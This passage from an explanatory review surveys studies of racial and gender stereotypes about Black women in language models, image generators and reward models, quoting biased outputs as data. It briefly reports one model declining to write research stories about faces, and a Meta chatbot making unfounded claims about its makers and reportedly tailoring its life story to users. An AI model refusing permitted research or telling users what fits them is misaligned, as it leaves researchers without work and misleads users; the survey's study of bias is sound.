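A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often as its share of the Census population would predict. White characters made up between 71 and 84 per cent of characters, depending on the model and setting, and no other racial group exceeded about 13 per cent. The median ratios for the other groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, so these groups appeared at least a third less often than their population shares would predict. The ratios combine men and women, whose representation may have differed within each group.

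For subordination, the researchers compared a group's share of the less powerful characters with its share of the more powerful ones:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=\frac{p(\text{group}\mid\text{subordinate})}{p(\text{group}\mid\text{dominant})}$$

If Black women were 6 per cent of the struggling students and 2 per cent of the star students, for example, their ratio would be 3. The researchers calculated this ratio for men and women of each race, in each model and each of the three settings, focusing on names with a strong racial association. Asian, Black, Latine and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 cases, and White characters in one of 30. Black women account for 15 of the 120 cases. The researchers report large ratios for them in nearly all models and settings, as they do for the other groups.

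The largest ratios are also the least stable. In a 2025 summary of the work, Shieh and colleagues note that Claude made a character called Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. If Claude had made him a star twice, the ratio would have halved. Such counts establish the direction of the difference but can't reliably distinguish a ratio of 700 from one of 1,400.

Amari was the most common name among female characters whose names were at least 60 per cent likely to belong to a Black person. The table compares counts for Amari with those for the equivalent names for Black men and White women, in stories where one character had more power.

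| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work | Dominant in a relationship | Subordinate in a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amari (Black women) | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jamal (Black men) | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 | 10 | 36 |
| Sarah (White women) | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 | 12,072 | 7,563 |

Amari is an exception to the general pattern because she is nearly always the star. But all of these star students came from PaLM 2, which gave the name to about one in twelve of the stars in its stories. The name almost disappears from stories about work and relationships. Including the neutral stories, Amari appears 1,430 times in half a million texts, and Sarah appears more than 82,000 times. Other distinctively Black women's names must have been rarer still, so the models left these women out more than they put them in low positions.

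Even a high subordination ratio would not be evidence of the Mammy stereotype. In the Mammy legend a Black woman cares for a white family, but in most of these stories the more powerful character helps the less powerful one. The researchers' main example of a Black character is Jamal, an unemployed father of three in a story by Claude 2.0. He cannot feed his children until a social worker called Sara arranges groceries and free meals for them. When he thanks her, she replies that helping people is her calling. The researchers call this a white saviour story because Jamal's troubles serve mainly to show how good Sara is. The relationship stories come closer to the Mammy legend because some subordinate characters do another person's chores, but the researchers report this for minority characters in general.

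### Struggle as a plot

Jamal's story is about hardship, as was that of Delilah Washington, the executive assistant in the GPT stories of 2022 and 2023. Newer models also tend to describe Black characters in terms of what they have overcome. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues showed this in *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026) by comparing invented people with real ones. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, on topics such as their average day, values and hopes. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, telling each model to answer as someone with a given participant's characteristics.

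The prompts came in four versions. The first gave only the person's race, the second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. Using each version for 126 people on three models produced 1,512 personas. The researchers then used the same statistical method as Cheng and colleagues to find distinguishing words, with White personas as the comparison.

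The words that distinguished Black personas included "african", "atlanta", "community", "resilience", "justice", "uplift" and "jazz". The Black participants' own distinguishing words included "skills", "career", "analytical", "tech" and "friends". Racial and cultural words remained prominent even when the prompt supplied an occupation and other details.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern "algorithmic othering", meaning that a model makes a minority identity highly visible but the person less believable. They name four resulting harms. Stereotyping reduces people to a few racial symbols. Exoticism makes them seem colourful and unusual, as when a Hispanic persona keeps mentioning salsa and an "abuela", or grandmother. Erasure leaves out the variety within a group, so its members become interchangeable. Benevolent bias presents a narrow role as a compliment, for instance by admiring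 people mainly for surviving hardship.

The comparison with real people is useful but probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers told the models which race to be, but they asked the participants only to describe themselves and took care not to prime them. A Black woman who had just read "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" might also have written more about race. Half of the prompts gave a gender, but the published word lists combine men and women, so "resilience" and "community" distinguish Black personas in general. Both words fit the Strong Black Woman stereotype better than the Mammy.

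A study of dialect comes closer to finding the stereotype of a Black woman whose role is to care for others. Researchers had models imitate interviews with speakers of African-American Vernacular English, then read ten interviews from each set (*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, 2026). The speakers often came from single-parent homes on the "wrong" side of town and had done whatever it took to survive. Some escaped through basketball or the military. In one interview generated by Google's Gemma model, the speaker calls their mother "a pillar" who "worked her tail off at the post office".

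This mother is devoted and tireless, but she works for her own child, not an employer's. She is much closer to the Strong Black Woman, or to a matriarch whom nobody blames. The researchers also found proud passages about Black history and language, and many phrases that recurred across interviews.

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, found a similar struggle story in South Africa. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot twelve names associated with different South African communities. Each chatbot completed two stories for each name, one beginning with the character getting out of bed and the other with the character collecting a school-leaving certificate. The researchers collected 96 stories in total, along with 16 answers to questions about economic development.

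Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, the areas to which the apartheid government confined Black residents. They were short of money, their families had made sacrifices for them, and they hoped for something better. White Afrikaner men had plans; for example, ChatGPT's character Schalk has a timetable for starting university and joining the engineering society. Grok's character Nompilo Tshuma, who shares a name with one of the researchers, wakes with a familiar weight in her chest, and her story centres on a text message from a former lover.

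These are the most recent models in any of the studies here, but the evidence is slight. Only two of the twelve names clearly belonged to Black women, which leaves 16 stories about them, and the researchers chose which passages to quote. Some of their contrasts also seem to compare a story from one opening with a story from the other. Schalk's timetable follows from his exam results, while Nompilo has only just got up. An opening about a school-leaving certificate is far more likely to lead to a paragraph about university, so it would be fairer to compare Nompilo's certificate story with Schalk's.

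The account used also affected the story. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, ChatGPT wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna logged in, the character became a South African academic who drinks rooibos tea. Results from an auditor's personal account may therefore reflect information the chatbot has about the auditor.

In these stories, who does the caring depends more on gender than on race. Mothers of every background weep, embrace their children and voice the moral, while fathers nod and smell of engine oil. The Black families stand out for their hardship and, in the stories about Black men, for a father who has often died or disappeared. McKenna and Tshuma connect the missing fathers with the Moynihan report, so the pattern fits the matriarch stereotype better than the Mammy.

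### How alike the stories are

A model can give every Black woman much the same life without any single story being insulting or implausible, so the problem appears only when someone compares many stories. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of lower-status groups as more alike than members of higher-status groups. The equivalent in a model's writing is called homogeneity bias.

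In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested GPT-3.5 for this bias in July 2023. They requested 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats that included biographies, social media profiles and horror stories. They collected 500 for each group in each format, or 52,000 in total.

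They then used BERT, an older language model, to convert each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meaning and phrasing get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is drawn as an arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, the similarity is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A set of 500 texts contains 124,750 pairs, and their average similarity measures how alike the texts are.

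The researchers rescaled the similarities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Texts about White men and White women both averaged −0.21, those about Black men 0.12, and those about Black women 0.13. So GPT-3.5 wrote more uniformly about Black people than about White people, by about a third of a standard deviation, but almost equally uniformly about Black women and Black men. The gap of 0.01 between those two groups is statistically significant only because there are so many pairs of texts, and the test treats the pairs as independent even though each text belongs to 499 of them. The uniformity of GPT-3.5's texts therefore depended on race, and gender made a noticeable difference only among Hispanic characters.

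Some of the sameness comes from the struggle plot. In one of the most similar pairs of stories about Black men, both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and follow a hero who defeats stereotypes through compassion.

Newer models show a similar racial gap. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also used embeddings, but they scored how different the answers were, so higher numbers mean more variety. When the prompt gave only a race, White personas scored 1.68 and Black personas 1.39. The real participants scored about 1.9 whether they were White or Black. The paper's formula, an average of one minus the cosine similarity, can barely exceed 1 for a large set of texts, so the researchers presumably rescaled the scores. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the numbers themselves.

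The evidence that stories about Black women in particular vary less comes from models that can process pictures. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, gave three such models computer-generated faces of Black men and women and asked for a 50-word story about each person. In all three models, stories about the women were more alike than stories about the men, by 0.63 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini and 0.40 for Llama-3.2. The paper gives 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo, but that figure seems to be a copying error, because its whole column repeats the results of a different comparison. Another table in the paper implies about 0.23.

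Each pair of faces showed the same invented person, once with features that people had rated as more typically Black and once with features rated as less so. In GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2, the more typical features made the stories about women more alike, by roughly 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations respectively, but hardly changed how alike the stories about men were. In GPT-4 Turbo, the effect was about the same for women and men. The researchers also wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to write stories about the faces.

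None of the faces belonged to White people, so the difference between Black women and Black men might arise mostly because the models write more uniformly about women of any race. The results for facial features make this less likely in two of the models, since that tendency wouldn't depend on how typically Black a woman looked.

A similarity score also doesn't show what the stories have in common. In two nearly identical stories by GPT-4o mini, a woman called Maya starts a community garden in a city and brings her neighbours together. A reader looking for the Mammy stereotype might notice how much Maya does for other people, but the score would be just as high if the stories shared a plot that had nothing to do with care. To find out whether care is the common theme, an auditor would have to read the stories, or at least count the characters who look after someone.

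The cause of the sameness is also uncertain. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, an earlier version of Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), offered two possible explanations. The training text may contain less about some groups, or it may describe them more narrowly. The researchers suggested training two otherwise identical models, one of them on racially balanced text. If that model wrote more varied stories about Black people, the amount of text would be at least part of the cause.

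### Liv

In 2023, Meta launched 28 AI characters, including Liv, whose Instagram profile called her a "proud Black queer momma of two". People could still chat with Liv after her account had stopped posting. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), Meta removed all 28 profiles in January 2025, after critics on social media called them "digital blackface". Some users had also complained that they couldn't block the characters. Meta said a bug caused this and that it was removing the accounts to fix it.

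Much of the anger followed a conversation between Liv and Karen Attiah, a *Washington Post* columnist. Liv said that her creators were mostly white and included no Black people, and that her existence was doing harm. Reporters widely repeated these statements, but they are poor evidence about Meta's staff. Chatbots produce plausible replies, and Attiah's questions made a confession a likely one. Nothing in the published exchange suggests that Liv had access to information about who built her.

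The profile itself is better evidence, though still modest. It introduced Liv by her race, sexuality and motherhood, much as the persona prompts in the studies did. She did not fit the Mammy stereotype, since the two children were her own. Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"* reports that Liv also said she changed her life story according to the user's apparent ethnicity. While the account was live, outsiders could have checked this claim, unlike her remarks about Meta's staff, by having people of different backgrounds ask about her childhood and comparing the answers.

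## The Jezebel: sexualised portrayals of Black women and girls

Companies train the leading chatbots to decline many sexual requests, so the Jezebel stereotype is harder to find in their output than the Strong Black Woman. Researchers have had to look for it in web text and in older or smaller models, or ask questions that aren't openly sexual.

### What models could learn from

In 2009 a friend told Safiya Noble, a scholar of digital information, to search Google for "black girls". The results were pornographic, although nothing in the query was about sex. In 2011 she tried the same search while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and again got a page of pornography. Her search history was full of Black feminist books and videos, but this did not change the results as she had thought it might. Noble (2018) tells the story in *Algorithms of Oppression*.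 In an extract that Time published, she counts the words on one first page of results. A crude word for the vulva appeared four times and "sugary" twice.

When Noble searched for Asian, Latina and white girls in 2013, the results sexualised or commercialised them too. By then Google had changed its results for "black girls", about five months after Noble wrote about the problem in a magazine, though she doesn't claim that her article was the reason. The association lasted longer in Google's advertising business. The Markup (2020), a news outlet that investigates technology companies, found that Google's keyword tool for advertisers offered hundreds of suggestions related to "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls", most of them pornographic. The suggestions for boys of the same groups were also mostly pornographic. The tool suggested nothing for "White girls" or "White boys", probably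 because Google had already blocked those terms. Google seems to have blocked the others soon after The Markup asked for comment.

Noble blames the search results partly on users' clicks and partly on advertisers' money. Clicks and advertising don't affect a language model in the same way. A few popular sites can fill the first page of search results, but a page ranked hundredth can count as much in a model's training text as the top result. A model is more likely to learn the Jezebel stereotype if sexual content makes up a larger share of its training text about Black women than of its training text about White women. Noble didn't measure those shares, and developers often try to remove pornography before training.

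Pornographic sites are an obvious place to look for such text. *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the titles of 5.4 million videos collected in July 2024 from xHamster, one of the most visited of these sites. Uploaders can tag a video with a nationality, and the researchers looked for words that were common in titles with one tag but rare in titles with others. The distinctive words in French titles included "beurette", a slang term for women of North African descent, and those in Saudi titles included "hijab" and "muslim". In American titles and those with no nationality tag, the words most closely associated with women described their looks, while men often appeared as plumbers or other manual workers.

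The study has no result for Black women because it grouped videos by nationality, not race. A Black American performer might appear in the American group or among the 3.5 million videos without a nationality tag. The closest group is the Nigerian one. Its 20 most distinctive words were mostly generic sexual terms, and its video titles resembled American ones.

This result doesn't count against the Jezebel stereotype, because pornographic titles describe women of every nationality as always wanting sex. To find out whether web text sexualises Black women more than others, researchers would also have to include ordinary writing and compare how much of the text about each group is pornographic. Chandio and colleagues also didn't test what a language model learns from such titles.

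### Finishing the sentence

One way to see what associations a model has learned is to give it half a sentence. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, had models complete sentences about men and women, then checked the endings against HurtLex, a list of offensive and hateful words. The HONEST score is the share of endings that contain a listed word:

$$\text{HONEST}=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{c\in C_K(t)}\mathbb{1}[c\text{ contains a listed word}]}{|T|\cdot K}$$

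Here *T* is the set of sentence openings, and *C*ₖ(*t*) is the set of *K* endings that the model gives for *t*. 𝟙 equals 1 if an ending contains a listed word and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives five endings for each of 20 openings, and 13 of the 100 endings contain a listed word, its score is 0.13, or 13 per cent. In the 2021 tests, 4.3 per cent of endings contained a hurtful word, and sexual promiscuity was a recurring theme in the endings about women.

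Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, extended the test to 270 marginalised groups in 25 countries. Their openings included "is known as a", "likes to" and "is very good at", each preceded by an identity such as "Haitian woman". For American groups, the scores were:

| Model | Year of release | HONEST score |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7b1 | 2022 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 24.2% |
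| Aya Expanse 8B | 2024 | 24.1% |
| Flan-T5-base | 2022 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.52% |

Elsafoury and Hartmann report that sentence endings about Black, African, African-American and Haitian women in the American data were often sexual or objectifying, while those about Arab and European women were less so. In one case, Llama completed a sentence about what a Black woman likes by naming sexual acts. The researchers didn't count the sexual endings, so "often" is their judgement from reading them.

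The scores alone would not have revealed the pattern. Bloom scored 26.0 per cent for both American women and American men, and Llama scored 23.0 per cent for both. "Black" had the highest average score of any American ethnicity, but "White" came second, ahead of "African-American". These averages combine every kind of hurtful word, so an ending that calls a man a criminal can count the same as one that calls a woman a whore. The word list also misses implicit stereotypes. A model could describe a woman as eager to please any man who walked in without using a listed word, and Elsafoury and Hartmann say that many of the stereotypes they read were implicit in this way.

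GPT-4's low score fits the idea that training on human ratings removes crude language. Bloom-7b1, which had no such training, scored about 50 times as high. But Aya Expanse had this training and still scored 24 per cent, so the training doesn't guarantee a low score. Flan-T5's score may be low because it sometimes answered in the wrong language or with stray computer code. Each ending could be up to 20 tokens (word pieces) long, which gives a listed word many chances to appear. All five models are at least two years old, and people now use far more capable ones.

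### Black girls seen as older

Psychologists study adultification, the habit of seeing Black girls as more mature than other girls their age, regardless of the girls' behaviour. Adults who think this way may punish a Black girl more harshly or assume that she is sexually active. Adultification draws on the Jezebel's sexual experience, the Sapphire's defiance, and the Strong Black Woman's supposed lack of need for protection.

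In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested language models for this bias between November 2024 and April 2025. They first asked seven models directly to rate Black, White, Asian and Latina girls on a scale from 1 to 5, repeating each question 50 times. Seven traits represented adultification: sassy, defiant, mature, intimate, innocent, dangerous to others, and not needing protection. They also asked how sweet, kind and gentle the girls were, to check whether a model simply gave one group higher ratings for everything.

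All seven models also rated Black girls above White girls for sweetness, kindness and gentleness, by an average of 0.43 points. The average gap on the adultification traits was 0.62, so only about 0.2 points of it is specific to adultification. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the two gaps was more than a full point. "Innocent" is an odd trait to include, since an adultified girl should seem less innocent, and the paper doesn't describe reversing the scale for it.

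GPT-4o was the exception, rating Black girls lower (1.83) than White girls (2.42) on the adultification traits. Castleman and Korolova suspect that OpenAI overcorrected. If so, the correction didn't extend to Latina girls, whom GPT-4o rated at 3.03.

For the indirect test, the researchers mentioned no race and relied on first names. They asked four of the models to invent profiles of two girls, such as Courtney and Aisha, and then decide what happened to each. In one task, the model chose who should have a test for sexually transmitted infections (STIs). In another, the girls had been on dates, and the model decided whether each had kissed the boy or held hands. The other tasks were about school punishment and guilt for a minor crime. There were 240 prompts for each task, and the score was a difference between two shares:

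$$\text{bias}=P(\text{adult outcome}\mid\text{Black name})-P(\text{adult outcome}\mid\text{White name})$$

The "adult" outcomes were the STI test, the kiss, suspension instead of detention, and guilt. A score of 0 means equal treatment. If a model always sent exactly one of the two girls for an STI test, a score of 0.20 would mean it chose the Black girl 60 per cent of the time.

The table compares the two kinds of test for the four models. The first column of numbers is the Black girls' average rating minus the White girls', and the rest are bias scores.

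| Model | Direct rating gap, adultification traits | STI test | Kissed | Suspended | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.59 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.71 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o gave the most careful answers when asked directly, but it was the only model that selected Black girls for STI tests significantly more often than White girls. It also defined adultification accurately when the researchers asked it to in January 2025. An auditor who had only asked for ratings would have passed GPT-4o, even though it showed the strongest sexual bias in the indirect test.

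The bias varied among girls who aren't White. GPT-4o sent Asian girls for STI tests less often than White girls, with a score of −0.14, and its score for Latina girls was 0.10, half the score for Black girls. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern in the dating task, with −0.17 for Asian girls and 0.11 for Black girls. None of the four models was significantly more likely to find Black girls guilty. The researchers suggest that developers had worked harder to reduce bias about crime. The larger model was more biased in both model families, but two pairs of models are too few to show that larger models are generally more biased.

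GPT-4o's STI result may come from medical writing rather than a broader association between Black girls and promiscuity, because American emergency doctors test Black teenagers for STIs more often than White ones. This explanation fits the dating task less well, so that task is better evidence of the Jezebel stereotype, although its scores are lower. Names can suggest a family's income as well as its race.

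The profiles show how a biased decision can look reasonable. In one written by Llama-3.1-70B, Erin is 16, talks back to her teachers and is upset about her parents' divorce. Latasha is 17, has been in a fight that damaged property, and works part-time to support her family. Erin gets detention and Latasha is suspended. The difference seems fair given the fight, but the model invented the fight, along with the job that gives Latasha an adult's responsibilities.

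### Pictures

Castleman and Korolova also tested four image generators by requesting pictures of Black and White girls in dresses. They had 192 people estimate each girl's age and rate how revealing her clothes were. When the requested age was 18, the Black girls looked older than the White girls by 2.2 years in pictures from Meta's generator and by 3.5 years in those from Playground v2.5. Playground's pictures also showed Black girls in more revealing clothes, by up to 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The largest difference for Meta's generator was 0.27. Image generators are separate systems with their own training data, so these results are only weak evidence of what a chatbot will write.

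The other two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, showed no significant racial difference in clothing, but their pictures of the older girls were more revealing overall than Meta's or Playground's. Similar scores can therefore mean that a generator sexualises both groups.

Image generators sexualise other women of colour as well as Black women. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) used software to score pictures from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. Pictures of Latin American women had an average "sexy" score as high as 0.63, compared with 0.11 for women from the UK.

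Part of the cause may be the reward models that developers use to improve pictures. These are programs that score an image, in many cases by predicting how much people would like it. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined what happens when a generator tries to raise that score. A generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture. The researchers left the generator alone and repeatedly adjusted the noise to get a higher score. In simplified form, they were looking for

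$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}R\big(G(\varepsilon,p),p\big)$$

where ε is the noise, *p* the prompt, *G* the generator and *R* the reward model. The prompts were innocuous, such as a request for a photo of a Black woman holding a mobile phone.

Optimising image generators for one reward model, PickScore, markedly changed what people wore and how they posed, and some of the women appeared without clothes as the score rose. Across three generators, it increased the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual to any degree by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore's developers trained it on the choices of anonymous people who typed prompts into a web app and picked the picture they preferred. As with Noble's search results, the clicks of people who happened to use the service shaped how women appeared to everyone else.

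These figures compare women with men, so they don't show whether PickScore sexualised Black women more than White women. Optimising for two other reward models, ImageReward and HPS, might remove Black women from pictures altogether. When the prompt named only an occupation, optimising for either one turned more than 80 per cent of the pictures of Black people into pictures that the researchers' software classified as White.

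Developers also train chatbots with reward models, but the people who rate chatbot answers usually follow written instructions, which may tell them to rate sexual content lower. The PickScore result is therefore only a reason to check reward models for text.

### What may remain in chatbots

GPT-4's HONEST score suggests that crude sexual endings were already rare in the best chat model of 2023. Today's leading chatbots also decline to write much explicit material, so someone who asks one for an ordinary story about a Black woman is unlikely to get an explicit version of the Jezebel. But a refusal doesn't remove what a model has learned. People who download an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, and may then find the old associations intact.

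Milder versions of the stereotype are harder to rule out because they don't break rules about sexual content. For example, a model might dwell on a Black woman's body where it would mention a White woman's job. The descriptions that Cheng and colleagues collected from GPT-4 in 2023 show little sign of this. None of the words that distinguished descriptions of Black women was clearly sexual, although "curvaceous" distinguished those of Latina women.

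A model might also portray a Black girl as "sassy" and worldly beyond her years. Castleman and Korolova asked about sassiness but published only averages across all seven traits. Even a high rating for "sassy" would be ambiguous, since the trait fits the Sapphire at least as well as the Jezebel.

There is better evidence for a third possibility, that models portray Black characters as more flirtatious or experienced. In the dating task, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B both had the Black girl kiss her date more often than the White girl did, even after extensive training on human ratings. A sexual-content filter would not flag a kiss. But the task was about teenagers and offered only two outcomes, so it can't show how often models would portray Black women as flirtatious in open-ended stories.

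Both of those models date from 2024, and newer models don't always repeat fewer stereotypes. *SAFARI* (2026) measured how often models endorsed stereotypes about people in four African countries, many of them about ethnic groups. In English, Gemini 3 Pro endorsed 18.7 per cent of the Nigerian stereotypes, compared with 8.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5, and its rate was also higher for the other three countries. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-4o on the Nigerian stereotypes and worse on the rest. These results aren't about sexual stereotypes in particular, but they are a good reason to repeat the dating task on current models before assuming that the bias has gone.

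## The Sapphire: anger and aggression attributed to Black women

Researchers first tested language models for the Sapphire, or Angry Black Woman, stereotype in 2019. Since then they have had models answer personality questionnaires as Black characters, judge the mood of real people's writing, and guess the intentions of someone telling a joke. Whether researchers find that models associate Black women more with anger depends a good deal on the method.

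### Early tests on embeddings

In 2019, people mostly used language models to turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. If a model associates Black women with anger, its embedding for "angry" should be closer to its embedding for a name typical of Black women than to its embedding for a name typical of White women.

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, built a test on this idea. They took first names common among Black women and among White women, along with adjectives from Collins's later writing on the stereotype and the opposites of those adjectives. They compared the words alone, then placed them in sentences with almost no other content, such as "This is" followed by the name. Each name *w* gets a score, its average cosine similarity to the angry adjectives *A* minus its average similarity to their opposites *B*:

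$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the gap between the Black names *X* and the White names *Y*, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Suppose two Black names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two White names score 0.02 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.052, so *d* is about 1.5. A positive value fits the stereotype.

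In the sentence version, three older systems, GloVe (0.62), InferSent (0.98) and GenSen (1.05), clearly showed the association. The newer GPT (−0.07) and BERT (−0.17) did not. This GPT is OpenAI's original 2018 model, an ancestor of the ones behind ChatGPT.

May and colleagues warn against concluding that the newer models are free of the stereotype, because their method can detect a bias but can't show that one is absent. The method also gave erratic results on questions that should have similar answers. BERT strongly associated men with mathematics and women with art (p = 0.00001), but showed no significant association when science replaced mathematics (p = 0.14).

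A second paper from the same year supports this warning. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, reran the test using the numbers for the name in its sentence as well as the numbers for the whole sentence. For GPT, the effect was −0.82 with the whole sentence's numbers and 1.04 with the name's. Across seven models and up to three ways of choosing the numbers, nine of the 20 results showed a significant association between Black women and anger, and none showed a significant association in the other direction. So the stereotype was present in some of these systems, but a researcher could find it or miss it in the same model depending on which numbers they used. Both papers compared Black women only with White women on this test, so the association might have been just as strong for Black men.

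### Questionnaires answered in character

Chatbots let researchers test for this stereotype more directly, by telling the model to be a Black woman and asking about her temper. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this in an audit of AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The audit covered three small models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and the open-weight Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, all well below the leading chatbots in ability.

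Each prompt gave the model one of 300 personas, which covered every combination of five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. For each persona, the model completed each of two questionnaires that psychologists use with people three times. This made 1,800 administrations per model and 5,400 across the three models. The system prompt was empty, and the model had to choose one of five fixed ratings for each statement.

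The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire has 29 statements, and total scores range from 29 to 145. One statement is about resorting to violence to protect one's rights, and another is about wondering what people want when they are especially nice. The Submissive Behaviour Scale has 16 statements, including one about giving way when interrupted, and total scores range from 16 to 80.

For each model and questionnaire, the researchers averaged a persona's three totals and fitted a regression:

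$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{race}}+\beta_{\text{gender}}+\beta_{\text{race}\times\text{gender}}+\beta_{\text{income}}+\beta_{\text{age}}+\varepsilon$$

The baseline, β₀, is the score of a White man with a middle income, aged 20 to 24. Each of the other β terms is the number of points that a characteristic adds or subtracts, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. Because the equation has its own term for combinations of race and gender, the plain "Black" coefficient compares Black men with White men, and the plain "woman" coefficient compares White women with White men. These are the aggression results:

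| Comparison | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men with White men | 1.06 (not significant) | 21.32 | 7.66 |
| White women with White men | −12.22 | −3.34 | −7.44 |
| Lower with middle income | 13.26 | 12.97 | 7.80 |
| Aged 65 and over with 20–24 | −20.48 | −12.50 | −4.77 |

Ministral's 21-point gap averages about three-quarters of a point per statement, which is large on a five-point scale. Qwen's gap averages about a quarter of a point. The additional term for Black women was not significant in either model, so the racial gap among women did not differ reliably from the gap among men. The prompts stated each persona's income, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the models assuming that Black people are poor.

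The models also scored other non-White male personas higher than White ones. In Ministral, Indigenous men scored 32.50 points above White men, Hispanic men 24.57 points and Asian men 9.23 points. Qwen ranked the groups in the same order, although its gap between Asian and White men was not significant.

Much of Ministral's gap comes from its unusually mild White personas. Averaged over gender, age and income, they scored 76.3, compared with 96.9 for GPT-5-nano's and 94.2 for Qwen's. Ministral's Black personas scored 97.1, lower than GPT-5-nano's (100.5), even though GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between Black and White men. An auditor who looked only at Black personas would have ranked Ministral as the least stereotyped of the three models.

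So Ministral seems to portray White people as unusually calm rather than Black people as unusually angry. The gap still isn't harmless, because someone who asks it for a Black companion may get a more combative one than someone who asks for a White companion. Comparing raw totals between models is also risky because they use the scale differently. For example, GPT-5-nano mostly answered 4 out of 5 for every race and almost never chose the midpoint.

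The submissiveness scores give little support to the Sapphire stereotype. A domineering figure should score low, but Black men did not differ reliably from White men in GPT-5-nano or Qwen, and in Ministral they scored 3.39 points higher. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the stereotype of Black women as hostile, although the coefficients they cite are for men.

All three models portrayed White women as less aggressive than White men, and other work finds the same tendency when prompts mention gender alone. In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), five models named the emotion that a man or a woman would feel in situations such as a serious argument with a loved one. They overwhelmingly chose anger for men and sadness for women. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues changed the genders in 11,270 quarrels from a Reddit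 forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Presenting the poster as a woman lowered the odds that a model would blame her by 9 to 52 per cent, depending on the model.

Neither study varied race, so this leniency may not extend to Black women. If it does, an auditor who compares Black women only with men could miss the Sapphire stereotype, because a general tendency to describe women as calmer could hide a racial difference among women.

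### From questionnaires to ordinary writing

Psychologists trust the aggression questionnaire because they have checked it against other evidence about the people who fill it in. A persona has no temper to report, so the model predicts which number such a character would choose. That number may have little to do with how the character talks when a user asks about her weekend. For instance, GPT-4o's careful ratings of Black girls poorly predicted its choices in Castleman and Korolova's indirect test.

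The total score is also an imprecise measure of the Sapphire stereotype, because it combines readiness for violence with bitterness, suspicion and openly disagreeing with friends. The Sapphire is mostly a scold, so a persona that agreed with the statements about arguing but rejected those about hitting people would match the stereotype well and could still have an unremarkable total. The audit would be much more informative if it reported results for Black women separately, with a score for each group of statements.

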